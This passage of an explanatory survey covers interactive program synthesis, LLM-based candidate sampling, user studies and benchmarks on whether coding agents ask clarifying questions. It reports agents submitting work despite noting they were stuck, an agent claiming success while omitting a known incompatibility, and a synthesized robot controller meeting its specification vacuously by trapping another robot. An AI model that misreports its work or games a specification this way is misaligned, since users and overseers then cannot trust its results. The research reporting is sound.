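The two rules agree when each question has only two answers, because both select the most even split. With more answers they can differ. Suppose one input splits eight equally likely candidates 4 to 4 and another splits them into groups of 5, 1, 1 and 1. The worst-case rule selects the first input because it always leaves four candidates, while information gain selects the second, which yields 1.55 bits on average but could leave five.

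Both rules look only one question ahead. Ji and colleagues prove that finding the plan with the fewest expected questions is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. They also show that minimax branch stays within a factor of order log₂ m of the best plan for m programs. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) instead proposes giving priority to questions for which every possible answer leaves a highly ranked program.

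Even one step of minimax branch is too slow if the synthesizer has to compare every program on every input. Ji and colleagues' SampleSy algorithm draws a sample of the remaining programs and uses a constraint solver to find the best question for that sample within two seconds. It draws more programs while the user is thinking. Before stopping, it checks that all the remaining programs, including those outside the sample, behave the same. A small sample can therefore lead to extra questions, but it doesn't make the final program less reliable. With at most 20 programs per sample, SampleSy needed only 3.6% more questions on program repair tasks than with up to 5,000, and 0.5% more on text editing tasks.

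A second algorithm, EpsSy, asks fewer questions but has a small risk of error. It stops when nearly all the sampled programs behave alike, or when a favored program is consistent with the answers to several questions chosen to challenge it. The table shows the average number of questions on 166 tasks.

| Method | Program repair (16 tasks) | Text editing (150 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Random distinguishing input | 12.96 | 4.08 |
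| SampleSy | 7.38 | 3.46 |
| EpsSy | 6.54 | 2.91 |

EpsSy returned a wrong program in 0.60% of runs. Choosing questions well nearly halved the number of questions needed on the repair tasks, but it saved about one question or less on text editing, where random questions worked quite well. The experiments used a simulated user that always answered correctly.

### Questions about code from a language model

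In a general-purpose language such as Python, a synthesizer can't check that no rival program remains, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always produce the same output. A language model can supply a sample of plausible programs, but the intended one may not be among them.

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, call a task ambiguous when a solution can meet all the stated requirements and still be unacceptable to the user. In their method, a language model writes several candidate solutions and several candidate questions. The method then works out which answer each solution implies for each question, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. The idea is that language models are better at writing solutions than at finding a question that separates solutions they haven't written down.

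Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this on 48 programming tasks from HumanEval and the harder APPS benchmark, using a reference program to answer the questions. Some questions gave an input and asked for the output, and others proposed a complete test to accept or reject. After four answers, the models wrote correct code more often when the method had selected the questions than when the models had simply written them themselves. An output can give more information than a yes or no, but it takes a person more work to provide. The method's advantage was smaller for the more capable models, and all the models in the study are now old, so the method may help current ones less.

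The method gave every sampled solution equal weight. In a separate experiment with an animal guessing game, Kobalczyk and colleagues also tried weighting the guesses by the model's own probabilities, which worked significantly worse. They suggest the model favored some animals too strongly. Their method also cannot detect whether a task is ambiguous or determine when it has asked enough questions.

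### A language model as the prior

In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) add a stopping rule and work out what it guarantees. They treat the language model as a prior over Python programs, so a program's prior probability is the probability that the model writes it when prompted with the initial examples.

The algorithm replaces the impossible test for exact equivalence with a finite one. Before asking the user anything, it draws a sample S of 64 inputs, which a language model generates to resemble the inputs the user cares about. Two programs count as equivalent if they agree on all of S. This groups programs into classes, and the algorithm looks for the class that contains the target, the program the user has in mind. It can run the candidates on S by itself, so the user only has to answer its questions.

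A program can agree with the target on all of S and still be wrong elsewhere. Chan and Cotterell bound this error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of S, every program f in the target's class satisfies

error(f) ≤ [ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / N

where p(f) is the program's prior probability, N is the size of S, and the error is the share of inputs on which f and the target differ, for inputs drawn in the same way as S. If p(f) is one in a million and δ is 5%, a sample of 64 inputs guarantees only that the error is at most 26%. To guarantee 1%, the sample would need about 1,700 inputs. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), a paper on multiple-choice questions for synthesis, notes that most existing methods likewise guarantee correctness only on a fixed set of inputs.

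The algorithm samples 64 programs from the language model and discards those that don't fit the examples. It then asks about the input in S with the highest expected information gain, removes the programs that contradict the answer, and repeats. When too few programs remain, it samples new ones from a prompt that includes the answers so far. The new prompt changes how likely the model is to write each program, so the algorithm weights each consistent program by its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the new one. It stops as soon as one class holds more than half of the weight and returns a program from that class.

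The number of questions depends on how plausible the target was at the start and how much each answer is sure to reveal. Suppose every answer carries at least γ bits, and the target's class starts with probability p, at most one half. Then the number of questions T satisfies

T ≤ ⌊(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

If no answer to a question has a probability above 1/2, every answer carries at least 1 bit and at least doubles the probability of the target's class. A class that starts at 1/1,000 therefore passes 1/2 after at most nine questions. If the most likely answer always had a probability of 7/8, as in the 7-to-1 split, an answer might carry as little as 0.19 bits, and the limit would rise to 47 questions. The target program f* is at most as probable as its class, so the number of questions needed is at most of order (1/γ) log(1/p(f*)).

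The algorithm may also stop on the wrong program. Chan and Cotterell prove that this happens exactly when some class with a higher prior probability than the target's class is consistent with every answer. Answers remove classes but don't change the relative probabilities of the rest. Suppose the target's class starts at 10%, a rival at 30%, and other classes at 60% in total. If the first answer removes all the others, the rival has 75% and the target's class 25%, and the algorithm returns the rival. It stops without querying an input that separates the two, which Jha's loop would have queried.

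If the target were a random draw from the prior, a class with 75% of the probability would contain it 75% of the time. So the stopping rule is reliable only to the extent that the language model's probabilities are accurate. The proofs also assume exact probabilities, but the algorithm estimates them from a few dozen programs.

### Results on hidden Python functions

Chan and Cotterell tested the algorithm on *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 1,114 Python functions. An agent sees some examples of a hidden function, can ask for its output on new inputs, and must write a program that behaves the same way. A testing tool then searches for inputs on which the two programs differ. The tool can miss differences, so some wrong programs may pass.

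Wei and colleagues tested 18 models. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 52.7% of the tasks when the functions had generic names and 59.5% when they had their original names. A name like "is_palindrome" describes the intent better than several more examples would.

Chan and Cotterell tested six small open models on the version with generic names, with up to 30 examples per task. They compared their algorithm with the benchmark's own agent, in which the model chooses its questions freely and stops when it is confident. Each cell of the table gives the agent's figure, then the algorithm's.

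| Model | Average examples seen, starting from 1 | Accuracy, starting from 1 | Accuracy, starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.0 / 15.8 | 13% / 17% | 13% / 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.6 / 12.9 | 13% / 21% | 14% / 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.5 / 9.0 | 15% / 23% | 16% / 32% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.1 / 10.8 | 25% / 33% | 30% / 42% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 13.3 / 5.9 | 6% / 24% | 11% / 33% |
| Ministral 8B | 16.2 / 13.5 | 24% / 17% | 26% / 23% |

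The algorithm was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than the agent (on Olmo, starting from ten examples) and needed up to 10.5 fewer examples (on Qwen 7B, starting from one), but it was less accurate on Ministral. The agent, unlike the algorithm, could submit up to two programs for checking and receive counterexamples.

Asking questions helped Qwen 32B solve 33% of the tasks, compared with 22% when the algorithm asked none and returned a program from the largest initial class. The choice of question mattered less. All the selection rules had similar accuracy, and information gain needed about one fewer example per run than random questions. It mattered more whether the language model had written a correct program at all, and accuracy was still rising when Chan and Cotterell increased the number of sampled programs to 256.

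Most failures were of two kinds. Of the runs that started from one example, between 13% and 49%, depending on the model, ended because no sampled program fitted the answers, a failure the user can at least see. Another 34% to 63% settled on a wrong program. If the prior were well calibrated, a class with more than half of the probability should be right more than half of the time, but for every model, most of the runs that settled on a program settled on a wrong one. The testing tool can reject a program that agrees with the target on all of S, which may explain some of these errors. However, Chan and Cotterell also compared the prior directly with the targets and found that the largest class was right far less often than its probability implied.

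They point out that the benchmark's functions may not be the ones people would find most plausible, so the prior might be better calibrated for real users. Stronger models would probably also write a correct program more often. But until someone has measured a model's calibration on the relevant kind of task, the fact that it assigns one candidate more than half the probability is a poor reason to stop asking questions.

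Chan and Cotterell's weighting reduced the number of examples needed compared with equal weights, without significantly changing accuracy. This contrasts with the animal game, but the tasks and weighting methods were different. A model's probabilities may be good enough to help choose questions even if they are too unreliable for deciding when to stop.

### When every candidate makes the same mistake

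In the earlier example, "Delete logs older than 30 days", suppose the user counts from a log's last change, but all 64 programs that the model writes count from its creation. Half of the programs delete a log that is exactly 30 days old, and half keep it. The algorithm asks about a log created exactly 30 days ago and never changed, and the user says to keep it. The 32 programs that remain agree on every input, but they all still count from creation.

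A question about a log created 60 days ago and edited yesterday would reveal the mistake. All 64 programs delete that log, so the predicted answer has a probability of 1, its entropy is −1 · log₂ 1 = 0, and the expected information gain is zero. The worst-case rule doesn't help either, since the predicted answer removes no candidates. The user has answered a sensible question correctly, but every remaining program will delete files that the user wanted to keep.

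*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains that if two implementations of a specification disagree, at least one has a bug, but agreement only suggests that they are correct.

Sampling more programs helps if the model sometimes reads the request correctly. If it does so 5% of the time, independently for each program, the chance that all 64 programs misread the request is only 4%. If it does so 1% of the time, the chance is 53%. Asking for variety can also help. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that asking the model for a "diverse" and "representative" set of animals made its guesses more varied, especially in small samples.

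Even with a correct program in the sample, the algorithm can choose a wrong one if it stops at a majority. Suppose the sample holds 64 equally weighted programs, of which 63 count from creation and agree on every input, while one counts from the last change. The larger class has 98% of the weight, so under Chan and Cotterell's rule the algorithm stops before the user answers any questions. If it continued until no rival remained, it would reach the question about the edited log, and the user's answer would decide between the two classes.

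If no candidate is right, the user has to check some outputs on which all the candidates agree. The user can pick the inputs at random but will need many of them. For a 95% chance of catching a mistake that affects one input in 20, the user needs to check 59 outputs, and for a mistake that affects one input in 1,000, almost 3,000. Questions based on disagreement require far fewer answers because they rely on the intended program already being among the candidates.

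## How people answer such questions, and whether coding agents ask them

Most experiments on choosing which questions to ask use a simulated user who always answers correctly. Real users misread questions, mistype outputs and lose patience. A coding agent also has to notice that a request leaves something unspecified before it can ask about it.

### Browsing programs and answering questions

FlashProg is an interface that Mayer and colleagues built for extracting data from documents. The user highlights a few examples in a document, and FlashProg highlights everything else that the top-ranked program would extract. If some of the highlighting is wrong, the user can correct the program through a program viewer or by answering questions.

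FlashProg's program viewer describes the program in English, with phrases such as "extract the second line." Microsoft had already added an option to display the code that an earlier tool synthesized, but one expert user commented, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." Clicking on a part of the program in FlashProg opens a list of alternatives for that part, with the number of highlights each one would add or remove. For example, a user wants to extract the author names from a bibliography, but the top-ranked program ends the list of names in the wrong place. The user corrects it by choosing a different ending, the first period after a capitalized word. Even a programmer might not think of that rule, but FlashProg previews its effect, so the user only has to recognize the right result.

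To build a question, FlashProg makes ten variants of the top-ranked program by swapping some of its parts for highly ranked alternatives. It runs them on the document and looks for the first place where a variant's output differs from the top program's. One program may highlight text that the other skips, or they may highlight overlapping pieces, such as "D. Richards" and "C. D. Richards". FlashProg asks which piece should be highlighted and offers "nothing" as a third option. The piece the user picks becomes a new example, or, if the user picks "nothing", both pieces become examples of what to leave out. The synthesizer then runs again.

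The first difference comes from the user's own document, so the question is about text the user knows, though another difference might be more informative. With only ten rivals, the options may not include the right output, and the user then has to add an example by hand.

Mayer and colleagues tested both interfaces with 29 people, all but one of whom had programmed before. Each person extracted data from three files: a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log of biology experiments. They could use highlighting on all three files, along with the program viewer on one and questions on another. Which file went with which interface varied between groups. Mayer and colleagues counted errors at 31 places in the output, which they had chosen beforehand because those places needed attention.

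People made fewer errors with the questions than with highlighting alone (p = 0.01). They also made fewer with the program viewer, but that result is less certain (p = 0.06). Errors did not differ significantly between the two interfaces, and neither changed how long the tasks took. The interfaces differed more clearly in how many people chose to use them. When the questions were available, 27 people (93%) used them, but only 13 (45%) used the program viewer, and nine of those 13 did not report using its lists of alternatives. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the viewer may have helped by making people look at the screen for longer, though the completion times don't show this.

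More than 50 other people started the study but quit before finishing the last task. The error counts include the tasks they finished, but the final ratings come only from people who stayed to the end, so the ratings are probably biased in FlashProg's favor. These people were somewhat more confident in their results after answering questions (p = 0.07). They were no more willing to trust the program on new inputs, which seems reasonable, since the questions covered only disagreements in the current file.

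### Multiple-choice questions about behavior

In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues describe Socrates, a tool that asks about a program's general behavior. In their main example, a user called Alice wants to blur every face in her photo collection except her own. She supplies one edited photo, in which hers is the only clear face. She is also the only blonde person in it, the only one smiling and the leftmost, so several programs would produce the same edit.

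An ordinary synthesizer might now show Alice a crowded photo and ask her to mark every face that should stay clear. Socrates describes an imaginary photo of three people instead. Alice is blonde and smiling but not leftmost. Person X is smiling and leftmost but not blonde. Person Y is blonde but neither smiling nor leftmost. Socrates then asks who should stay unblurred, and each of four candidate programs implies a different answer:

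| Faces the program leaves clear | Result in the imaginary photo | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's | Alice | Only Alice |
| Smiling faces | Alice and X | Alice and X |
| Faces with blonde hair | Alice and Y | Alice and Y |
| The leftmost face | X | None of the above |

Formally, a question consists of a precondition φ, which describes a class of inputs, and postconditions ψ₁, …, ψₖ, which describe possible outputs. Every candidate must satisfy exactly one postcondition on all inputs that meet the precondition. When the user chooses ψᵢ, Socrates keeps only the candidates that satisfy it.

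The disambiguation power of a question Q is the share of candidates that even the least helpful answer would remove:

DP(Q) = 1 − max over i of |Hᵢ| / |H|

Here H is the candidate set and Hᵢ contains the candidates that fit answer i. For the four programs above, every answer leaves one candidate, so the disambiguation power is 3/4. Choosing the question with the highest power is the same as using the worst-case rule of Ji and colleagues with equal weights. Socrates also subtracts a penalty for complexity, because a question that splits the candidates evenly doesn't help if people can't understand it.

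Searching for the best precondition and the best answers together would take too long, so Socrates looks for the precondition first. For each pair of candidates, it finds conditions under which their outputs must differ. It then picks a short combination of conditions that separates as many pairs as possible. Next it groups the candidates by what they do under that precondition, merges the groups into a few of similar size, and finds a short description for each that distinguishes it from the others. A language model translates the result into English.

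Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks: 80 on tables, 15 on JSON data, and 62 on editing or finding images. Socrates found a correct program for every task. The best earlier methods failed on about a quarter of the table and JSON tasks and 15% of the image tasks. The paper's introduction gives their failure rate as "up to 36%" of benchmarks, but that figure applies only to the 15 JSON tasks, where one of the earlier methods, SampleSy, solved 63%.

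This comparison used a simulated user who answered every question correctly, and the candidate set always included the correct program. The earlier methods mostly failed because they compared candidates only on a fixed list of inputs, whereas Socrates reasons about whole classes of inputs.

In a separate study of how well people answer, 18 computer science students each worked on three of the four kinds of task, once with Socrates and once with an earlier method that asks for the output on a specific input.

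| Task | Correct answers, multiple choice | Correct answers, giving the output | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 / 98.8 |
| JSON data | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 / 70.5 |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 / 38.6 |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 / 21.2 |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 / 55.9 |

Barnaby and colleagues describe the multiple-choice answers as 38% more accurate, which is the relative improvement from 64.1% to 88.5%, or about 24 percentage points. The difference in accuracy is statistically significant overall, but the difference in time is significant only for tables, which students otherwise had to type out in full. Only 13 or 14 students on average worked on each kind of task, so the results for each kind are less certain than the overall result.

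The students made ordinary mistakes. One student, asked to count the messages sent to each address in a four-row table, wrote 2 instead of 3. In a JSON task, the correct program output "null" for a missing value, but a student left the entry out. In an image search, a student overlooked a bicycle that was out of focus and half hidden behind other objects. Wrong multiple-choice answers are harder to learn from because they don't show the reasoning behind the choice.

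### What one wrong answer does

Socrates is guaranteed to find the intended program only if the user answers every question correctly, and it needed four to six questions per task on average. If people answer 88.5% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, they will get four in a row right only 61% of the time. At 64.1%, the accuracy of the students who had to give outputs, they will do so only 17% of the time. Socrates would therefore probably not keep its perfect score with real users, although its advantage over the earlier methods might grow.

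One wrong answer can lead to the wrong program because these methods discard every candidate that contradicts an answer. In the squaring example, x + 2, 2x, x² and "always 4" all fit f(2) = 4. Suppose the synthesizer then asks for f(3), and the user types 6 instead of 9. Only 2x fits both answers, so the synthesizer returns it without asking another question that might have exposed the mistake.

Efficient questions make this problem worse. The synthesizer can choose a program once it has the answer for input 3, so it doesn't ask the further questions that would expose the slip. If it had also asked for f(4) and received 16, no candidate would have fitted all the answers, and it could have told the user that something was wrong.

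Noise-tolerant synthesis treats answers as evidence that may contain errors. Handa and Rinard (2020), in *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Data*, look for a program that balances low complexity against low loss, which measures how badly the program disagrees with the examples. The simplest loss is the number of examples the program gets wrong, but for text it can count typing errors, so that an output with one wrong letter adds less loss than a completely different one. Ordinary synthesis assigns infinite loss to any disagreement. Their system could sometimes find the correct program even when every example contained an error.

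In the squaring case, suppose the answers are f(2) = 4, f(3) = 6, f(4) = 16 and f(5) = 25. The program x² disagrees with one answer, 2x with two, and x + 2 and "always 4" with three each, so the synthesizer chooses x². The penalty for complexity matters too, because some cubic polynomial passes through all four points, including the wrong one. Without the penalty, a synthesizer whose language can express that cubic would choose it and reproduce the user's mistake.

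Tolerating wrong answers requires asking more questions. If each answer is right 88.5% of the time, asking three times and taking the majority raises the figure to 96%, but only if the mistakes are independent. A student who thinks that missing values should be left out will leave them out every time. The answers will then consistently describe the wrong program, and repeating the questions will not reveal the error. Noise-tolerant synthesis therefore helps more with slips than with misunderstandings.

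### Whether coding agents ask

When a language model writes the code, a proposed test can serve as a question. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called TiCoder. A model writes several programs and tests, the user says whether a test shows the intended behavior, and TiCoder uses the answer to discard or rerank the programs. In a study with 15 programmers, those using TiCoder were more likely to judge AI-generated code correctly and reported less mental effort. In a larger experiment with an idealized simulated user, the success rate rose by about 46 percentage points on average within five interactions.

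TiCoder always asks, whereas a coding agent usually decides for itself whether to ask and, on the evidence so far, seldom asks enough. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 real issues from Python projects and had a language model remove the details needed to resolve them. A second model, which had the full text, played the user. The agents almost never asked questions unless the instructions mentioned asking.

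Vijayvargiya and colleagues then gave the agents a random mixture of full and shortened issues and told them to ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened issues. When the instructions stressed that its success depended on asking, that share fell to 18%, and the model asked needlessly about only 3% of the full issues. Other models responded less well. Qwen 3 Coder fixed full issues about as well as Sonnet 4 but never asked a question under any of the instructions. With stronger encouragement, Llama 3.1 asked about nearly every issue, full or shortened.

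Those models are now old, but newer ones have had similar trouble. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks with three to five gaps each, half in software engineering and half in database queries. The gaps were missing values, ambiguous requirements and contradictions, and many became apparent only after the agent had started work. The agents could call a tool that supplied the missing information if they asked about the right thing. The table gives the software engineering results, with three attempts per task.

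| Model | Tasks passed with full information | Tasks passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The drop in tasks passed makes agents seem worse at asking questions than they are. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could hardly ever pass by guessing, so failing to ask about one gap usually meant failing the task. An agent with a 35% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 1.5% of the time. With many real requests, a sensible guess is often right, so failing to ask matters less. Even so, asking about roughly a third of the important gaps is a poor result.

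The reasons differed between models. The GPT models rarely detected missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 detected it more often but did not always act on it, and in 45% of one class of failures on the database tasks, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask about missing information. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps covered. After training, the model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and training on database queries also improved its questions about software.

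*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models ask the necessary questions on short programming problems, using a benchmark that lists those questions. GPT-5.5 asked 15% of them when its prompt let it choose between asking and writing code. Of the questions it did ask, 59% were on the list. The agent programs Claude Code and OpenHands, both running the small open model Qwen3.8-27B, asked 6% and 8% of the necessary questions, respectively. When a request was already complete, OpenHands still asked needless questions 32.5% of the time, compared with 5% for Claude Code.

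### How much asking improves the code

Fang and colleagues' method, CONTRA, uses distinguishing inputs to decide which questions are worth asking. A language model proposes many questions, with two plausible answers to each, and then writes three programs for each answer. For each question, CONTRA runs all six programs on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if, on some input, at least two of the three programs for each answer give the same output, and that output differs between the two answers. Requiring two programs to agree makes it less likely that a bug in one will be mistaken for a difference in meaning.

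With CONTRA, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the necessary questions instead of 15%, and half of its questions were necessary. The final code improved much less, passing the tests on 64.6% of the underspecified tasks, compared with 62.5% when GPT-5.5 decided for itself whether to ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate rose from 56.1% to 57.3%.

A study of larger projects found a far bigger effect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, created 100 tasks from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client for as long as it liked, and then had to build the software without further help. The researchers also ran two of the models without a client and with the complete requirements:

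| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks after asking questions. The agents had explicit instructions to clarify important details, so these results show what asking can achieve but don't measure how often agents ask on their own.

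The two studies probably disagree because guessing works better on the short problems than on Li and colleagues' tasks. Those tasks leave out details such as how to start the program and what form its output should take, and the acceptance tests depend on these details. GPT-5.5 passed most of the short problems while asking few of the listed questions, so it presumably guessed many of the answers correctly. Fang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

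Agents also don't always use what they are told. After the questioning, Li and colleagues tested each agent's understanding of the requirements in a separate run. The agents still gave wrong answers about 3–6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. When an agent's answer about a requirement was wrong, its code met that requirement 34–68% of the time, compared with 86–91% when the answer was correct.

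All of these agents questioned simulated users. In *SWE-Clar*, another model checked each of the client's replies before the agent saw it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. The results therefore don't account for mistakes like those the students made when answering Socrates, so the benefit of asking real people could well be smaller.

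### Interrupting the user or guessing

A simple calculation shows when a question is worthwhile. Suppose the agent's own guess would be wrong with probability p, the user's answer would be wrong with probability e, a wrong choice costs L and an interruption costs c. If the agent follows whatever answer it gets, guessing costs pL on average and asking costs c + eL. Asking is better when

c < (p − e) · L

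If the agent's guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, the user's answer has a 10% chance, and a wrong choice wastes three hours, asking is worthwhile as long as the interruption takes less than 36 minutes. The students took about a minute to answer, so the agent should ask. But if the agent's guess is wrong only 5% of the time, asking makes the result worse even if the interruption takes no time. This is most likely to happen with technical details that the user has never thought about. People are presumably more reliable about what they want than about the exact output of a program.

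In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 underspecified software tasks, unnecessary questions could also waste the user's effort without improving the result, partly because they filled the model's context with irrelevant information. Trinh and colleagues therefore score agents by the harmonic mean of the share of gaps they ask about and the share of their questions that are relevant. An agent that covers 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5% if 8% of those questions are relevant.

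An agent can reduce the burden by reading the existing code first. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 did this and needed four questions per issue on average, whereas Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately and needed six to get about as much information. Exploring first also helps an agent notice what it needs to ask. On the database tasks, 61% of the gaps prompted a question from Claude Opus 4.6 when it could explore the database, but only 11% did when it had only the written request.

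Waiting too long is also risky, because the client may no longer be available and the agent may have built on a wrong assumption. In the Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the original request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. It therefore seems best for the agent to explore first, ask most of its questions together before writing much code, and interrupt later only about gaps that emerge during the work.

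The hard part is estimating p and L. An agent that doesn't notice a gap has in effect set p to zero, and L can grow for weeks if nobody notices the wrong choice. Fang and colleagues describe a request to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library for web requests. The agent reported success without mentioning that the library still allowed older versions of another package, with which Brotli would not work. A user might discover this only much later.

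Agents can also finish the work first and then list the choices they made. Fang and colleagues built an add-on for Claude Code that does this by having a second model review the request and the changes without seeing the agent's own report. On 40 small tasks, the add-on listed 262 decisions, and 116 of them (44%) appeared only in the second model's review. The add-on also made the agent's final reports more useful. In those reports, 46% of decisions came with an account of what the request had left open, what the agent chose and a plausible alternative, compared with 3% without the add-on.

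Such a list does not interrupt the work, and the user can skip the decisions that don't matter. But someone still has to read the list. The add-on found more than six decisions per task, and each task changed only one function.

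## Formal specifications met in unintended ways

Questions to the user cover only the inputs that somebody thinks to ask about. If the user can write the requirements as a logical formula, a tool called a verifier can prove that the program's output satisfies the formula for every possible input. But the proof covers only what is in the formula. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, points out that no algorithm can establish that a specification matches the user's intent.

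Sorting is a simple example. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in order, meaning that no element is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two elements that could be out of order. Adding requirements rules out such programs one kind at a time:

| Requirements on the output | An unintended output they allow for [3, 1, 2] |
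|---|---|
| In order | [ ] |
| In order, same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, same length, every element occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| In order, a rearrangement of the input | none |

A rearrangement contains every value exactly as often as the input does. A list of numbers has only one sorted rearrangement, so the last version of the specification determines the output completely. It is still incomplete for customer records sorted by surname, because two customers called Smith could come out in either order. If the user wants them to stay in their original order, the specification needs another requirement.

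### Proposing programs and looking for counterexamples

A verifier can also help to find the program. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a synthesizer proposes programs and a verifier looks for inputs on which they fail. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes a loop with these steps:

1. The synthesizer finds a program that satisfies the formula on a small set of inputs.
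2. The verifier searches all possible inputs for one on which the program violates the formula.
3. If it finds such a counterexample, it adds the input to the set and the synthesizer tries again.
4. If there is none, the program satisfies the formula everywhere and the loop ends.

Suppose the user wants the larger of two non-negative whole numbers, x and y. A complete formula for the result r is

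r ≥ x ∧ r ≥ y ∧ (r = x ∨ r = y)

The last part requires the result to be one of the two numbers. If the synthesizer tries short programs first, the loop could go like this:

| Round | Candidate | Counterexample (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | (0, 1), because 0 is less than 1 |
| 2 | y | (1, 0), because 0 is less than 1 |
| 3 | x + y | (1, 1), because 2 is neither number |
| 4 | y if x ≤ y, otherwise x | none |

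Each candidate must work on all the earlier counterexamples. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) traces the method to program sketching. As in Jha and colleagues' loop, every round excludes at least one candidate, so the loop ends if the language contains finitely many programs.

Suppose the user forgets the last part of the formula and writes only r ≥ x ∧ r ≥ y. The first two rounds stay the same, but in the third the verifier finds no counterexample to x + y, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is never less than either of them. The loop therefore ends with a program that returns 5 for the inputs 2 and 3. The verifier worked correctly, and a faster one would give the same result.

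The oracle in Jha and colleagues' loop could have caught this error. A person asked for the output on (2, 3) will answer 3 even if no one has written down the rule. Counterexample-guided synthesis checks programs against the formula instead of asking a person, so it never tests a requirement the user forgot to include.

### Controllers that make their own assumptions false

The programs discussed so far return an output and stop. Reactive synthesis, which Alonzo Church posed as a problem in 1962, produces programs that keep running and respond to an environment they don't control. Examples include controllers for robots and air traffic.

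Few controllers can do their job in every conceivable environment, so the specification usually has the form

A → G

where A is an assumption about the environment and G is what the controller guarantees. In logic, an implication is true whenever its "if" part is false. A controller can therefore meet the specification by making A false, without ever delivering G. This is one form of vacuous satisfaction, which means meeting a specification in a way that makes its demands empty.

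A controller can meet its specification by making one of the specification's assumptions fail. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers et al., 2014) compares such a controller to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player. In the paper's technical example, a controller must grant every request in the next time step, provided that requests keep coming forever and nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. If the controller never grants anything, a second request would break the assumption about repeats, and without a second request, the assumption that requests keep coming fails. The controller therefore meets its specification by doing nothing.

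A synthesis tool produced this kind of behavior for a robot in a small maze. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes the maze, which has two rows of three cells. Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so the middle column is the only way between the rows.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Our robot's goal | Corridor | Other robot's goal |
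| Lower row | Other robot's start and goal | Corridor | Our robot's start and goal |

Each robot has to keep visiting both of its goals forever. The robots can't occupy the same cell, and the other robot moves before ours in each turn. Our robot's controller may assume that the other robot will keep visiting its own goals, since otherwise it could park in the corridor and make the task impossible.

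A sensible controller waits for the other robot to pass through the corridor and then goes through itself. The synthesis tool slugs instead produces a controller that, if the other robot hesitates at the start, moves our robot one cell left into the corridor and keeps it there forever. This traps the other robot in the lower left cell, so it can never reach the upper right one, which makes A false and A → G true. Our robot never reaches its own upper goal either, because it never leaves the corridor. If the other robot goes through the corridor immediately, our robot moves into the lower left cell and stays there, which also makes A false.

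### Remedies and their costs

Requiring A and G together would rule out the blocking robot, but no controller can guarantee A when the other robot can stand still, so the synthesizer would report that the task is impossible.

A milder rule forbids the controller from violating a guarantee before the environment has violated an assumption. Bloem and colleagues explain that this rule excludes the controller that never grants requests, because it violates its guarantee one step after the first request, while the environment is still meeting its assumptions. But the rule covers only requirements that can fail at a definite moment. If the specification requires a grant "eventually" instead of in the next step, the controller never clearly fails, so the rule allows it to refuse all grants.

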